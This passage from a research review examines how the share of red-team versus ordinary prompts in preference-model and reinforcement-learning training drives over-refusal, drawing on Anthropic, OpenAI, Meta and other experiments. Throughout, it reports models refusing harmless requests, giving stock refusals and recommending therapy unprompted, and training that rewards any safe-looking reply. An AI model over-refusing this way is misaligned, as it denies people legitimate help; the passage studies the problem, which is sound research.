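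### Where the threshold account can fail

The derivation assumes that training finds the best possible policy for the mix, but language models do not always use frequencies so well. *Represented but misread* (2026) gave models a base rate in the prompt and measured how far it shifted their judgments. The judgments of models trained only to predict text shifted too little, while those of two models with further training shifted more than the benchmark. Frequencies in training data may affect models differently from a rate stated in a prompt.

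Training data can also change $d'$, which the account holds fixed while the threshold moves. Dong and colleagues trained four models to judge whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Training on correct answers improved how well the models separated good uses from bad ones and moved their thresholds close to neutral. Accuracy on new questions of the same type rose by 17 to 24 percentage points, but the improved separation did not carry over reliably to other tests. Extra red-team prompts could likewise teach a model to recognize harmful requests. If refusals of harmful requests rose but refusals of harmless ones did not, better separation would be a more likely explanation than a lower threshold.

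The simple formula fits the fine-tuning experiment in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* less well. About 5% of the training prompts were harmful, so the threshold would be 20 if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. At that threshold, a model with a $d'$ of 2.4 should refuse about 48% of harmful requests and under 1% of borderline ones. But the two larger models gave safe answers to more than 90% of the harmful prompts and refused more than 20% of the borderline ones.

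Higher stakes could explain part of the gap, but to reach 90% refusal of harmful requests at that separation, refusing one would have to be worth about 24 times as much as answering a harmless one. A simpler explanation is that the 20,000 ordinary instructions probably included very few that sounded dangerous, so nearly all the dangerous-sounding training prompts were harmful. For a borderline prompt, the relevant $p$ is the red-team share among similar prompts, which could be close to 100% even when the overall share is 5%.

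*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) supports this focus on resemblance. It found that models were most likely to over-refuse harmless prompts whose internal representations lay near those of harmful ones. Adding thousands of prompts about recipes and spreadsheets would lower the share of red-team prompts, but might do little to stop a model from refusing someone who asks how to kill a computer process.

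### A refusal is easier to learn than a good answer

After seeing models over-optimize for harmlessness, Bai, Jones and colleagues proposed an explanation that does not depend on ambiguous prompts. They argue that a model can probably score very well on a red-team prompt just by saying that it cannot answer, which only requires recognizing that the request is harmful. Answering an ordinary request well requires the relevant knowledge and skill, and the right answer is different each time.

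An invented learning curve shows how this could interact with the mix. Suppose that practice reduces a model's shortfall from a perfect score exponentially. For red-team prompts, the shortfall drops to 37% of its starting value after 1,000 prompts. For helpfulness prompts, the same improvement takes 20,000. With 20,000 training prompts in total, the results are as follows:

| Red-team share of the training prompts | Shortfall left on red-team prompts | Shortfall left on helpfulness prompts |
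|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.1% | 61% |
| 20% | 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 37% | 39% |

When half the prompts are red-team prompts, the model has learned all it can about refusing but still has a lot to learn about helping. Cutting that share to 20% barely worsens its responses to red-team prompts and makes it noticeably more helpful. An even split can therefore favor refusing over helping, even though it looks neutral.

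Refusing and helping share parameters in a real model, so training on one can affect the other, which the account so far ignores. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* found that learning to refuse harmful prompts also made the model more likely to refuse other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similarly the model treated them. In its smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training.

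*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* analyses this spillover through gradients, the directions in which training examples push a model's parameters. In Llama 2, harmful prompts paired with refusals pushed the parameters in similar directions, while ordinary prompts pushed them in more varied ones. In an idealized case where each push moves the model one unit, 100 pushes in the same direction move it 100 units, while 100 in unrelated directions move it about 10.

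Suppose the model faces a borderline prompt, and let $m$ be the log-probability of refusing it minus the log-probability of answering helpfully. After one small training step on harmful prompts,

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar g_{\text{harm}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$ is the combined gradient from the harmful prompts. The other two terms are the gradients for teaching the model to refuse the borderline prompt and to answer it. The angle brackets measure how closely two gradients align. If the gradient from the harmful prompts aligns more with the gradient for refusing than with the one for answering, the step makes the model more likely to refuse the borderline prompt. The measurements on Llama 2 showed this pattern.

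Over-refusal can therefore grow even when every label in the data is correct. But the equation covers only the training steps on harmful prompts. Correctly labelled borderline prompts counteract this growth, and the net result depends on how many there are and how strong their effect is. Both gradient studies used supervised fine-tuning, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to preference models or reinforcement learning.

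The argument from difficulty depends on judges accepting the stock reply. If they consistently prefer refusals that give a reason and suggest something better, the stock reply no longer gets the top score. The model then has to learn something about each harmful request, and the difference in difficulty shrinks.

### Where the predictions differ

All three accounts predict that a much larger share of red-team prompts will tend to make a model more cautious, so we would need to change the training in other ways to tell them apart.

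| Change to the training | Share of signal | Ambiguous prompts | Unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feedback model applies the constitution to everyday requests as well | Principles about accuracy and clarity gain influence | Borderline refusals barely change, because everyday requests look different | Everyday answers improve, with little loss of caution |
| Borderline prompts replace everyday ones, at the same red-team share | The effect depends on which principles separate the new answers | Over-refusal falls, but more harmful requests may get through | Over-refusal falls as the model learns to answer these prompts |
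| The amount of data doubles, at the same mix | Shares stay the same | The threshold stays the same, unless separation improves | Helpfulness catches up |
| Judges prefer explained refusals to stock ones | Principles that reward explanation gain signal | The choice between refusing and helping changes little | Stock replies lose their advantage |

The third change is a useful check because many experiments vary the number of examples along with the proportions. If doubling all the data reduces excess caution, that caution came at least partly from too little training on helpfulness, and the ratio of red-team to helpfulness prompts cannot fully explain it.

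## What happens to a preference model when the proportions change?

Preference models are convenient for testing these accounts because researchers can remix existing comparisons and retrain without collecting new labels. Bai, Jones and colleagues did this with HH-RLHF in 2022.

### Eleven mixes of the same size

The mixes ran from 100% helpfulness comparisons to 100% red-team comparisons in steps of 10 percentage points. Every mix contained 42,000 comparisons, roughly the number of red-team comparisons available for training, so adding red-team comparisons meant removing helpfulness ones. The models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. The researchers measured how often each model gave the higher score to the better answer on separate helpfulness and red-team test sets. In the red-team set, the better answer is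 the one crowdworkers did not choose, because they were picking the more harmful reply.

Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on red-team comparisons did "significantly worse than chance" on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing about helpfulness should still get about 50% by guessing, so the model trained on red-team comparisons must have learned something from them that makes it favor the worse response to ordinary requests. If it had learned to reward apologies and short replies, for example, it would prefer "Sorry, I can't help with that" to a cake recipe.

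The paper plots the accuracies as curves without listing the values, so the comparison here relies on the curves' shape. For large models, the average accuracy across the two test sets rises steeply as the mix moves away from either extreme, then stays almost flat. These models apparently need only a modest share of each kind of data to learn both. For small models, the average has a distinct peak in the middle and falls gradually as the mix becomes less even.

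Because the total is fixed, the amount of each kind of data changes along with its share. A mix with 10% helpfulness data has only 4,200 helpfulness comparisons. The researchers fitted a formula to models trained on helpfulness data alone, which gives an idea of how much that shortage matters:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{8\times 10^{4}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, a tenfold cut in $D$ lowers accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. If a model lost much more than that, the competing red-team data would be the more likely cause.

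### Changing the weight of red-team comparisons

A companion experiment kept all the data and changed how much the red-team part counted. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly a model's scores fit the labels. The researchers multiplied the red-team part of it by a factor λ:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

The tested values of λ, the weight on the red-team data, were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. There were about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team comparisons, so if each counts equally at λ = 1, the red-team data has 31% of the total weight. Its share rises to 48% at λ = 2, 58% at λ = 3 and 82% at λ = 10. Average accuracy on the two test sets was higher at λ = 2 or 3 than at 1, which is unsurprising because the average counts both sets equally and those values bring the training weights close to even.

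Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased red-team data's share of the weight from under a third to over four fifths. Helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. Bai, Jones and colleagues also describe these figures as increases in the error rate, which is consistent only if they are percentage points.

This is good evidence that large preference models can tolerate an uneven mix, at least on familiar comparisons. The test sets came from the same two crowdworker tasks as the training data, and in those tasks the prompt usually shows whether it calls for help or caution. So a model could keep nearly all of its accuracy on them even if its threshold for refusing borderline prompts shifted substantially.

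Red-team comparisons made up 57% of the preference model's training data in the 2022 constitutional run, which is far from the steep ends of these curves. For a large model, a moderate change in that figure would probably have had little effect on accuracy. The experiment behind the curves gives no evidence about how principles compete within a constitution, because people labelled all of its data.

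### Does the model sort prompts before it scores answers?

Bai, Jones and colleagues suggest that preference models classify the data before choosing a score. If so, larger models might be less affected by uneven mixes because they are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones. The proportions should then matter little once a model has learned both standards and can identify when each applies.

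Another experiment in the same paper allows a partial test. The researchers recorded a language model's activations (the internal numbers it computes) as it read helpfulness and red-team prompts, then tried to tell the two kinds of prompt apart using only those activations.

Their first method used no red-team examples. It calculated the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations for helpfulness prompts, then scored each new prompt's activations $x$ by how unusual they were:

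$$(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) \;-\; (x-\mu)^T\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

The first term measures distance from the typical helpfulness prompt, allowing for how activations normally vary together. The second measures the same distance but ignores those relationships. Subtracting the second from the first gives more weight to unusual *combinations* of activations. The other method was a linear classifier trained on the activations, using a few red-team examples copied enough times to balance the helpfulness examples.

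The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen red-team prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen helpfulness prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last two columns are conversions that assume the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width.

| Model size | Red-team examples used | AUROC | Equivalent separation ($d'$) | Best accuracy on an even split |
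|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 billion | 0 | about 0.85 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 52 billion | 10 | 0.94 | 2.2 | 86% |
| 13 million | 10 | 0.86 | 1.5 | 78% |

The classifier separated the kinds of prompt better with larger models, as we would expect if the suggestion were right. But it worked on a language model with fixed parameters, so the result shows only that information about the kind of prompt is available inside that model, not that a preference model uses it.

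The smallest model's result counts against the simplest version of this explanation. With ten red-team examples, the 13-million-parameter model separated the prompts about as well as the largest model did with none. A preference model sees thousands of such examples. Small models may recognize a red-team prompt but still struggle to learn two standards for scoring answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found evidence that the sorting is incomplete. They also used their range-of-scores method to estimate how much of the variation in scores the text accounts for. The share was 0.89 for a model trained on helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained on harmlessness data and 0.53 for one trained on both. If the text reliably showed which standard applied and the model used that information, the combined figure should have been close to the other two.

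Some developers separate risky prompts from ordinary ones outside the preference model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, argues that a single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as judge answers, so Meta trained separate safety and helpfulness models. During reinforcement learning, it used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

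*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar division. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It assigned each general query to one dataset and used the matching model's score. Under this design, adding safety data cannot change how the helpfulness model scores an answer.

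### Specialist and mixed models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared reward models trained on only the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, only the harmlessness half, or all 161,000 comparisons. They used three sizes each from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 language model families and trained every version from three different random starting points, for 54 models in total. They tested the models on the public benchmarks RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

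The table gives average accuracy on some of the RewardBench tests, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Answer that should score higher | Harmless-only | Mixed | Helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | The helpful reply | 5.8% | 63.9% | 91.4% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | The refusal | 98.7% | 86.1% | 11.5% |
| Dangerous requests | The refusal | 95.8% | 41.6% | 0.2% |
| Offensive requests | The refusal | 99.0% | 87.0% | 18.7% |
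| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | The stronger model's reply | 17.8% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| LLMBar, adversarial "neighbor" pairs | The reply that follows the instruction | 74.3% | 21.4% | 23.5% |

The specialists did far worse than chance on several tests, as in 2022. The harmless-only models preferred a refusal for about 94% of XSTest's safe prompts. But training only on harmlessness doesn't always push a model below chance. The harmlessness-only model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained was at chance on ordinary requests.

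The mixed models usually fell between the specialists, but their position varied widely. They favoured refusing most offensive requests but fewer than half of the dangerous ones. They were trained on all of both specialists' data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the gap.

Harmlessness training helped on LLMBar's adversarial tests, where the worse reply looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. The harmless-only models scored 64% to 74% on the four versions, compared with 21% to 41% for the helpful-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes models more robust to answers that are only superficially helpful.

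Another possibility is that the harmless-only models dislike polished, detailed replies. This would raise their scores only when the polished reply is wrong, which would also explain their 17.8% on AlpacaEval. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, they scored 44%, compared with 61% for the helpful-only models. The training data could teach this preference, since *Llama 2* reports that answers average 46 tokens in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 88 in its helpfulness data.

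### Interference inside the mixed models

To look for the source of the conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova examined neurons, the individual units in a model's layers. For each specialist, they selected the 10% most active on its own kind of data. Of the neurons selected for either the helpful or the harmless specialist, about 50% were selected for both. For random sets with the same distribution across layers, the overlap was 30%.

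They then switched off groups of neurons in the mixed models:

| Neurons switched off | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both sets | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmless set only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpful set only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

With a 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, so some of its greater effect could come from its size. But the difference on the harmlessness tests is more than eightfold, which is too large for size to be the main reason.

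Important shared neurons could still help with both goals. To check, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored each test +1 if both specialists' activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tests was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. This is fairly direct evidence of conflict on harmlessness tests only, since the average on helpfulness tests was −0.04, which is close to no pattern.

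The "behavioural retention" measure is less informative. It is the mixed model's accuracy on the test items that at least one specialist got right, which was 62% for harmlessness tests and 57% for helpfulness tests. But when the specialists choose opposite answers in a pair, one of them is always right, so the measure becomes little more than the mixed model's overall accuracy, which was 61% on the harmlessness tests.

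The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero than the specialists', even on items the mixed models ranked correctly. This difference doesn't show up in accuracy, but it could matter in reinforcement learning, which uses the scores themselves.

### Does scale remove the tension?

The 2026 results can be compared across sizes on held-out HH-RLHF data, the kind of test used in 2022. The last column, calculated from the others, is the gap between the mixed model and the average of the two specialists.

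| Base model | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

In the SmolLM2 family, the gap almost disappears at the largest size, which agrees with the 2022 finding. GPT-2 shows no such trend, although the mixed GPT-2 large models varied a lot between training runs.

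Performance on the outside benchmarks is less reassuring. Averaged over the harmlessness tests, the mixed 1.7-billion-parameter model nearly matches the harmless-only one, at 72.1% against 72.5%, but it does much better on safe prompts and much worse on some harmful ones. It scores 68% on XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 4% for the harmless-only model. On Do Not Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse, it scores 41% against 92%, even though the two models differ by only one point on familiar data.

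None of this directly contradicts the 2022 result. The largest model in the 2026 study is about one-thirtieth the size of Anthropic's largest, and Tanwar and Atanasova did not vary the mix. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that the tension between the two goals shrinks in larger preference models, but they still expected it to be real and to reduce performance somewhat.

Evidence from larger models is suggestive but indirect. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, ranked ten of the best, including some with 70 billion parameters, separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.57. With only ten models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. Choosing models for their high overall scores also tends to produce a negative correlation, since a model that is weak on one measure makes the list only if it is strong on the other.

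Meta's safety model is more useful evidence about very uneven mixes. Meta trained it on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data, and found that the 10% particularly helped it choose between two safe answers. *Llama 2* reports that the safety model still scored only 55.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, while the helpfulness model, whose training data included some safety comparisons, scored 72.0%. On the harmlessness comparisons, the safety model scored 74.7% and the helpfulness model 71.0%. The two models differed in more than their proportions, so the mix may not fully explain the difference in scores. But a small share of helpfulness data evidently wasn't enough for the safety model to judge ordinary answers well.

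## What happens to a model's behaviour when the proportions change in reinforcement learning?

A large preference model can learn to score responses to both harmful and ordinary prompts well, even from quite an uneven mix of comparisons. But this doesn't guarantee a balanced assistant, because reinforcement learning uses its own mix of prompts.

### Exaggerated replies in the 2022 assistants

Partway through their project, Bai, Jones and colleagues noticed that many of their assistants gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. These assistants recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. This made them much less useful, and traces of this behaviour remained in later versions.

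The researchers concluded that training had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. Their evidence came from a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained against a preference model of the same size. At intervals during training, they sampled the assistant's answers to new prompts, scored them with that preference model, and compared the scores with those of answers in the human comparison data. The assistant's scores rose into the upper tail of the data's scores on red-team prompts but stayed in the ordinary range on helpfulness prompts, which suggested room to improve on helpfulness.

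An answer to a red-team prompt can reach the upper tail of scores without being very good, because few of the answers in that data were good. Preference models are also less reliable at high scores, so further gains in score may not have meant better answers.

To address the problem, Bai, Jones and colleagues used a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They say this "partially resolved" it, but they report no before-and-after measurement. The fix was only partial because the model gets more practice at helping from these prompts but can't learn from them how to reply better to a hostile request. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it, but their labels contained little guidance on how to do that.

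### Changing the prompts under written rules

OpenAI ran a more controlled test two years later. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, had a model grade answers against detailed written rules during reinforcement learning. For each answer $c$ to a prompt $p$, the grader estimates the probability that various statements are true, such as that the answer contains an apology or judgmental language. A simple weighted sum of these features is then added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

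$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $\phi_i$ are the features and $w_i$ their weights. Unlike the principles in constitutional AI, these rules feed directly into the reward.

Which rules apply depends on the class of prompt:

| Class | Example | Ideal answer | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | A request for malicious code | A brief apology and a statement that the model can't help | 2,679 |
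| Soft refusal | A request for methods of self-harm | An empathetic reply that declines and gently encourages the user to seek help | 513 |
| Comply | A question about stealing a base in baseball | A full answer | 2,679 |

The comply class contains ordinary requests as well as borderline ones. The counts in the table follow human labels, but the rule-based runs used automatic labels. People agreed with only 85% of the automatic comply labels, so the true mix is a little uncertain.

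Mu and colleagues then varied the prompts in three ways:

| Change to the reinforcement-learning prompts | Effect on safety | Effect on over-refusal | Effect on refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a larger percentage of the safety prompts | Improves | Rises slightly | Improves the most |
| Raise the ratio of hard-refusal to comply prompts | Improves | Rises | No single trend reported |
| Raise soft-refusal prompts to about the number of comply prompts | No harm | No harm | Soft refusals improve |

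The researchers present these results in graphs without a table, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size. At the default settings, about 94% of the tested model's answers avoided disallowed content, and it answered about 94% of comply prompts. The test set had 588 comply, 565 hard-refusal and 185 soft-refusal prompts. Because results varied a lot late in training, the researchers averaged five checkpoints.

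The percentage in the first row is the share of the safety collection that the model sees in training. Nearly half of that collection consists of comply prompts, so using more of it adds almost as many prompts that reward helping as prompts that reward refusing. Over-refusal still rose slightly. Refusing may generalise to other prompts more easily than helping does, as the gradient studies found in fine-tuning, but a slight rise in noisy results is weak evidence for that.

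The second row is the most direct evidence about the mix. A shifting threshold for ambiguous requests could explain the trade-off, but a reward that favours refusal everywhere can't, because the rules penalize refusing a comply prompt. However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of proportions from that of quantities. The researchers drew on a fixed collection of prompts, so changing the ratio probably also changed how many of each class the model saw.

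The soft-refusal result looks more like a case of too few training prompts. Mu and colleagues say that the default mix had about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as comply prompts, although their counts give a ratio nearer a fifth. A good soft refusal is also harder to learn than a stock apology. Adding soft-refusal prompts improved the model's style without visibly worsening anything else, so increasing one class's share need not harm performance on another.

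The experiment comes close to constitutional training because a model applies written rules, but the class of the prompt decides which rules apply. A rule in favour of refusing therefore never competes with a rule in favour of helping on the same prompt. Changing the ratio affects how often training uses each set of rules, but it doesn't test what happens when a feedback model draws principles at random from one list.

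The model's behaviour depends on the reward as well as the prompts. When the researchers kept the safety prompts but left the rules out of the reward, the model was less safe. When they replaced the rules with a reward model trained on human safety labels, over-refusal rose sharply on the same prompts, which suggests that the labels were a separate cause.

### A limit on average harm

A developer can set a limit on harm and let training find the balance, instead of searching for the right proportions. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked every answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety marks trained a separate cost model, which gives harmful answers a positive cost and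 safe ones a negative cost. Zero therefore separates safe answers from harmful ones, whereas a preference-model score has no meaningful zero.

Ideally, no answer to any prompt would have a positive cost. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

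$R$ and $C$ are the reward and cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. Writing $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C$ for the left side of the constraint, training solves

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\bigl[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\,J_C(\theta)\bigr]$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the cost is safely below it. It serves the same purpose as the fixed weight on red-team data in the preference-model experiment, but adjusts automatically during training.

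The researchers applied this for three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. For comparison, they also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adaptive method.

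The adaptive multiplier doesn't make the prompt mix irrelevant, because the average cost is an average over prompts. Let $p$ be the red-team share, and let $c_R$ and $c_H$ be the average costs on red-team and helpfulness prompts. The constraint becomes

$$p\,c_R + (1-p)\,c_H + d \le 0$$

Suppose $d$ is zero and answers to helpfulness prompts have an average cost of −4. The limit on red-team prompts then depends on their share:

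| Red-team share of the prompts | Highest average cost allowed on red-team prompts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

In this invented example, safe answers about recipes offset harmful answers about weapons. The more ordinary prompts there are, the more harm the same limit permits. Adding red-team prompts makes the limit harder to meet, which raises $\lambda$ and makes the model more cautious.

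Dai and colleagues changed their mix in every round. Prompts unrelated to safety stayed between 27% and 30% of the total. Safety-related prompts that counted as already solved grew from 7% to 45%, while unsolved ones, excluding those from new attacks, fell from 66% to 17%. The researchers also added 464 prompts from new attacks in the second round and 636 in the third. Solved prompts presumably had low costs and so loosened the constraint much as ordinary prompts do, while successful attacks tightened it. The fall to 2.45% therefore reflects the changing prompts as well as the algorithm, and the researchers credit the attacks with making the model safer.

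*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this weakness of average limits "safety compensation". In its experiments, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe late in Safe RLHF training. Its alternative counts every negative cost as zero, so a safe answer can't offset a harmful one. With this method, only a few answers per batch remained unsafe. In the example above, it would lower the limit on red-team prompts to zero at any mix, though the mix could still affect how quickly the model reaches that limit.

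Later methods also move away from the simple average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Five shares of harmful prompts

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the mix in reinforcement learning, in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason before answering, using 2,000 prompts in every run. The share of harmful requests varied between runs, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

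The reward came from a moderation tool that scores how harmful an answer is when the prompt was harmful, and from a general reward model that measures how well the answer completes the task when it was harmless. The mix of prompts didn't affect how either scorer worked, so this experiment isolates the reinforcement-learning stage better than the 2022 work did.

The researchers tested safety with 400 harmful tasks from the HarmBench benchmark, using four attack methods, and tested over-refusal with XSTest's safe prompts. As the harmful share rose, the models resisted more attacks but refused more safe prompts. Their reasoning also became shorter. Models trained to reason had a better trade-off between safety and over-refusal than models trained on the same mixes without reasoning, but changing the mix still improved one at the expense of the other.

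When the model was trained only on harmful prompts, the reward quickly levelled off, its answers got shorter, and it began refusing harmless requests too. Any safe reply earned the maximum reward, so training did not favour thoughtful replies over other safe ones. Bai, Jones and colleagues had seen a milder form of this problem with crowdworkers' labels, whereas here an automatic scorer gave the reward.

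Changing the share of harmful prompts barely affected the model's behaviour when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning or a form of direct preference optimization on the same prompts. One likely reason is that fine-tuning tended to overfit to its training prompts, as Kim and colleagues found. Another is that fine-tuning gives the model a particular answer to copy for each prompt, whereas reinforcement learning lets it discover that one kind of answer earns a good reward on many prompts. Either way, an effect measured at one training stage may not carry over to another.

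They also tried changing the reward instead of the mix, by scoring answers to harmful prompts with the general reward model. This produced a trade-off close to the one from mixing in harmless prompts, but over a narrower range. The threshold account predicts roughly this result, since changing the mix and changing the stakes are interchangeable under it. Including ambiguous prompts among the harmless ones lowered refusals without reducing safety.

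These results come from one small model. Because the total number of prompts was fixed, the 90% run had only 200 harmless prompts, and that shortage could explain some of its over-refusal. Still, the direction agrees with OpenAI's result, which came from a different model, reward and set of prompts.

### Prompts that stop teaching

The nominal mix can be misleading in this kind of training. Kim and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. If $r_i$ is the reward for one answer, its advantage is

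$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the prompt has no effect through the reward.

A harmful request therefore soon drops out of the effective mix if the model always refuses it or never handles it safely. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses the second case by supplying safe reference answers. In its test on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, this raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. Many of the harmful prompts already in the mix had apparently been providing too little useful feedback.

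Suppose refusing a harmful request earns 1 and complying earns 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, raising the reward for refusing to 10 also leaves every advantage unchanged. But doubling the number of harmful prompts doubles the number of examples that push the model towards refusing. With two-valued rewards, the mix therefore affects GRPO training more than the stakes do, so the two are less interchangeable than the threshold account assumes.

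The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection, gives an equation for how a behaviour spreads under this kind of training. If a fraction $\pi$ of the model's answers show the behaviour, and $L$ is the log-odds of showing it, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe, and $g$ is how far the behaviour's reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations. Reflection fitted the constant on one run and found that the equation correctly predicted whether bad habits would grow or shrink under different rewards.

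The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is largest when a behaviour appears in half the answers. If a model refuses half of harmful requests, the factor is 0.25. If it wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones, the factor is about 0.02, so training corrects these over-refusals about 13 times more slowly for the same advantage. With eight answers per prompt, only about 15% of harmless prompts would produce a refusal to learn from. This could be another reason models become cautious early in training and rare over-refusals persist.

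### Results from later training runs

Reflection's safety training showed the trade-off in a much larger model. Safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the reinforcement-learning mixture for one of the two models that taught Beam. Those tasks included five harmful requests for every harmless one. The judge marked refusals of harmless requests as failures, and Reflection dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably.

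| Stage | Refusal of harmful requests | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +8.3% | −10.5% |
| Distillation into the final model | −4.4% | +9.9% |

Distillation here means training the final model to imitate the safety teacher and another teacher built mainly for other skills. Over the two stages, refusal of harmful requests rose by about 4% and compliance fell by about 1%, both in relative terms on Reflection's own test. Reflection saw the same swing towards caution and back in successive versions.

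Harmful requests made up only about 4% of the mixture, so a model can evidently shift towards refusal even when their overall share is small. Their high share within the safety tasks may matter more, because the prompts in those tasks most resemble borderline requests. But Reflection didn't vary either proportion, and other parts of the training could have contributed to the shift. About 3% of the mixture taught the model to decline factual questions it couldn't answer, and the report mentions a risk of this habit spreading to other tasks.

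Removing safety prompts from reinforcement learning can lower a model's safety score, though the size of the effect can depend on its earlier training. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts split between safety and general tasks with reinforcement learning on 5,000 general prompts. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the final safety score was 13.2 points lower without the safety prompts. The difference was only 1.4 points for a version that had already been trained on safety and general reasoning together, in an extra stage after pretraining.

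What the model learned earlier can therefore make it much less dependent on the mix. General ability changed little in both cases, but the tests mostly covered mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, so they wouldn't necessarily reveal a change in borderline refusals.

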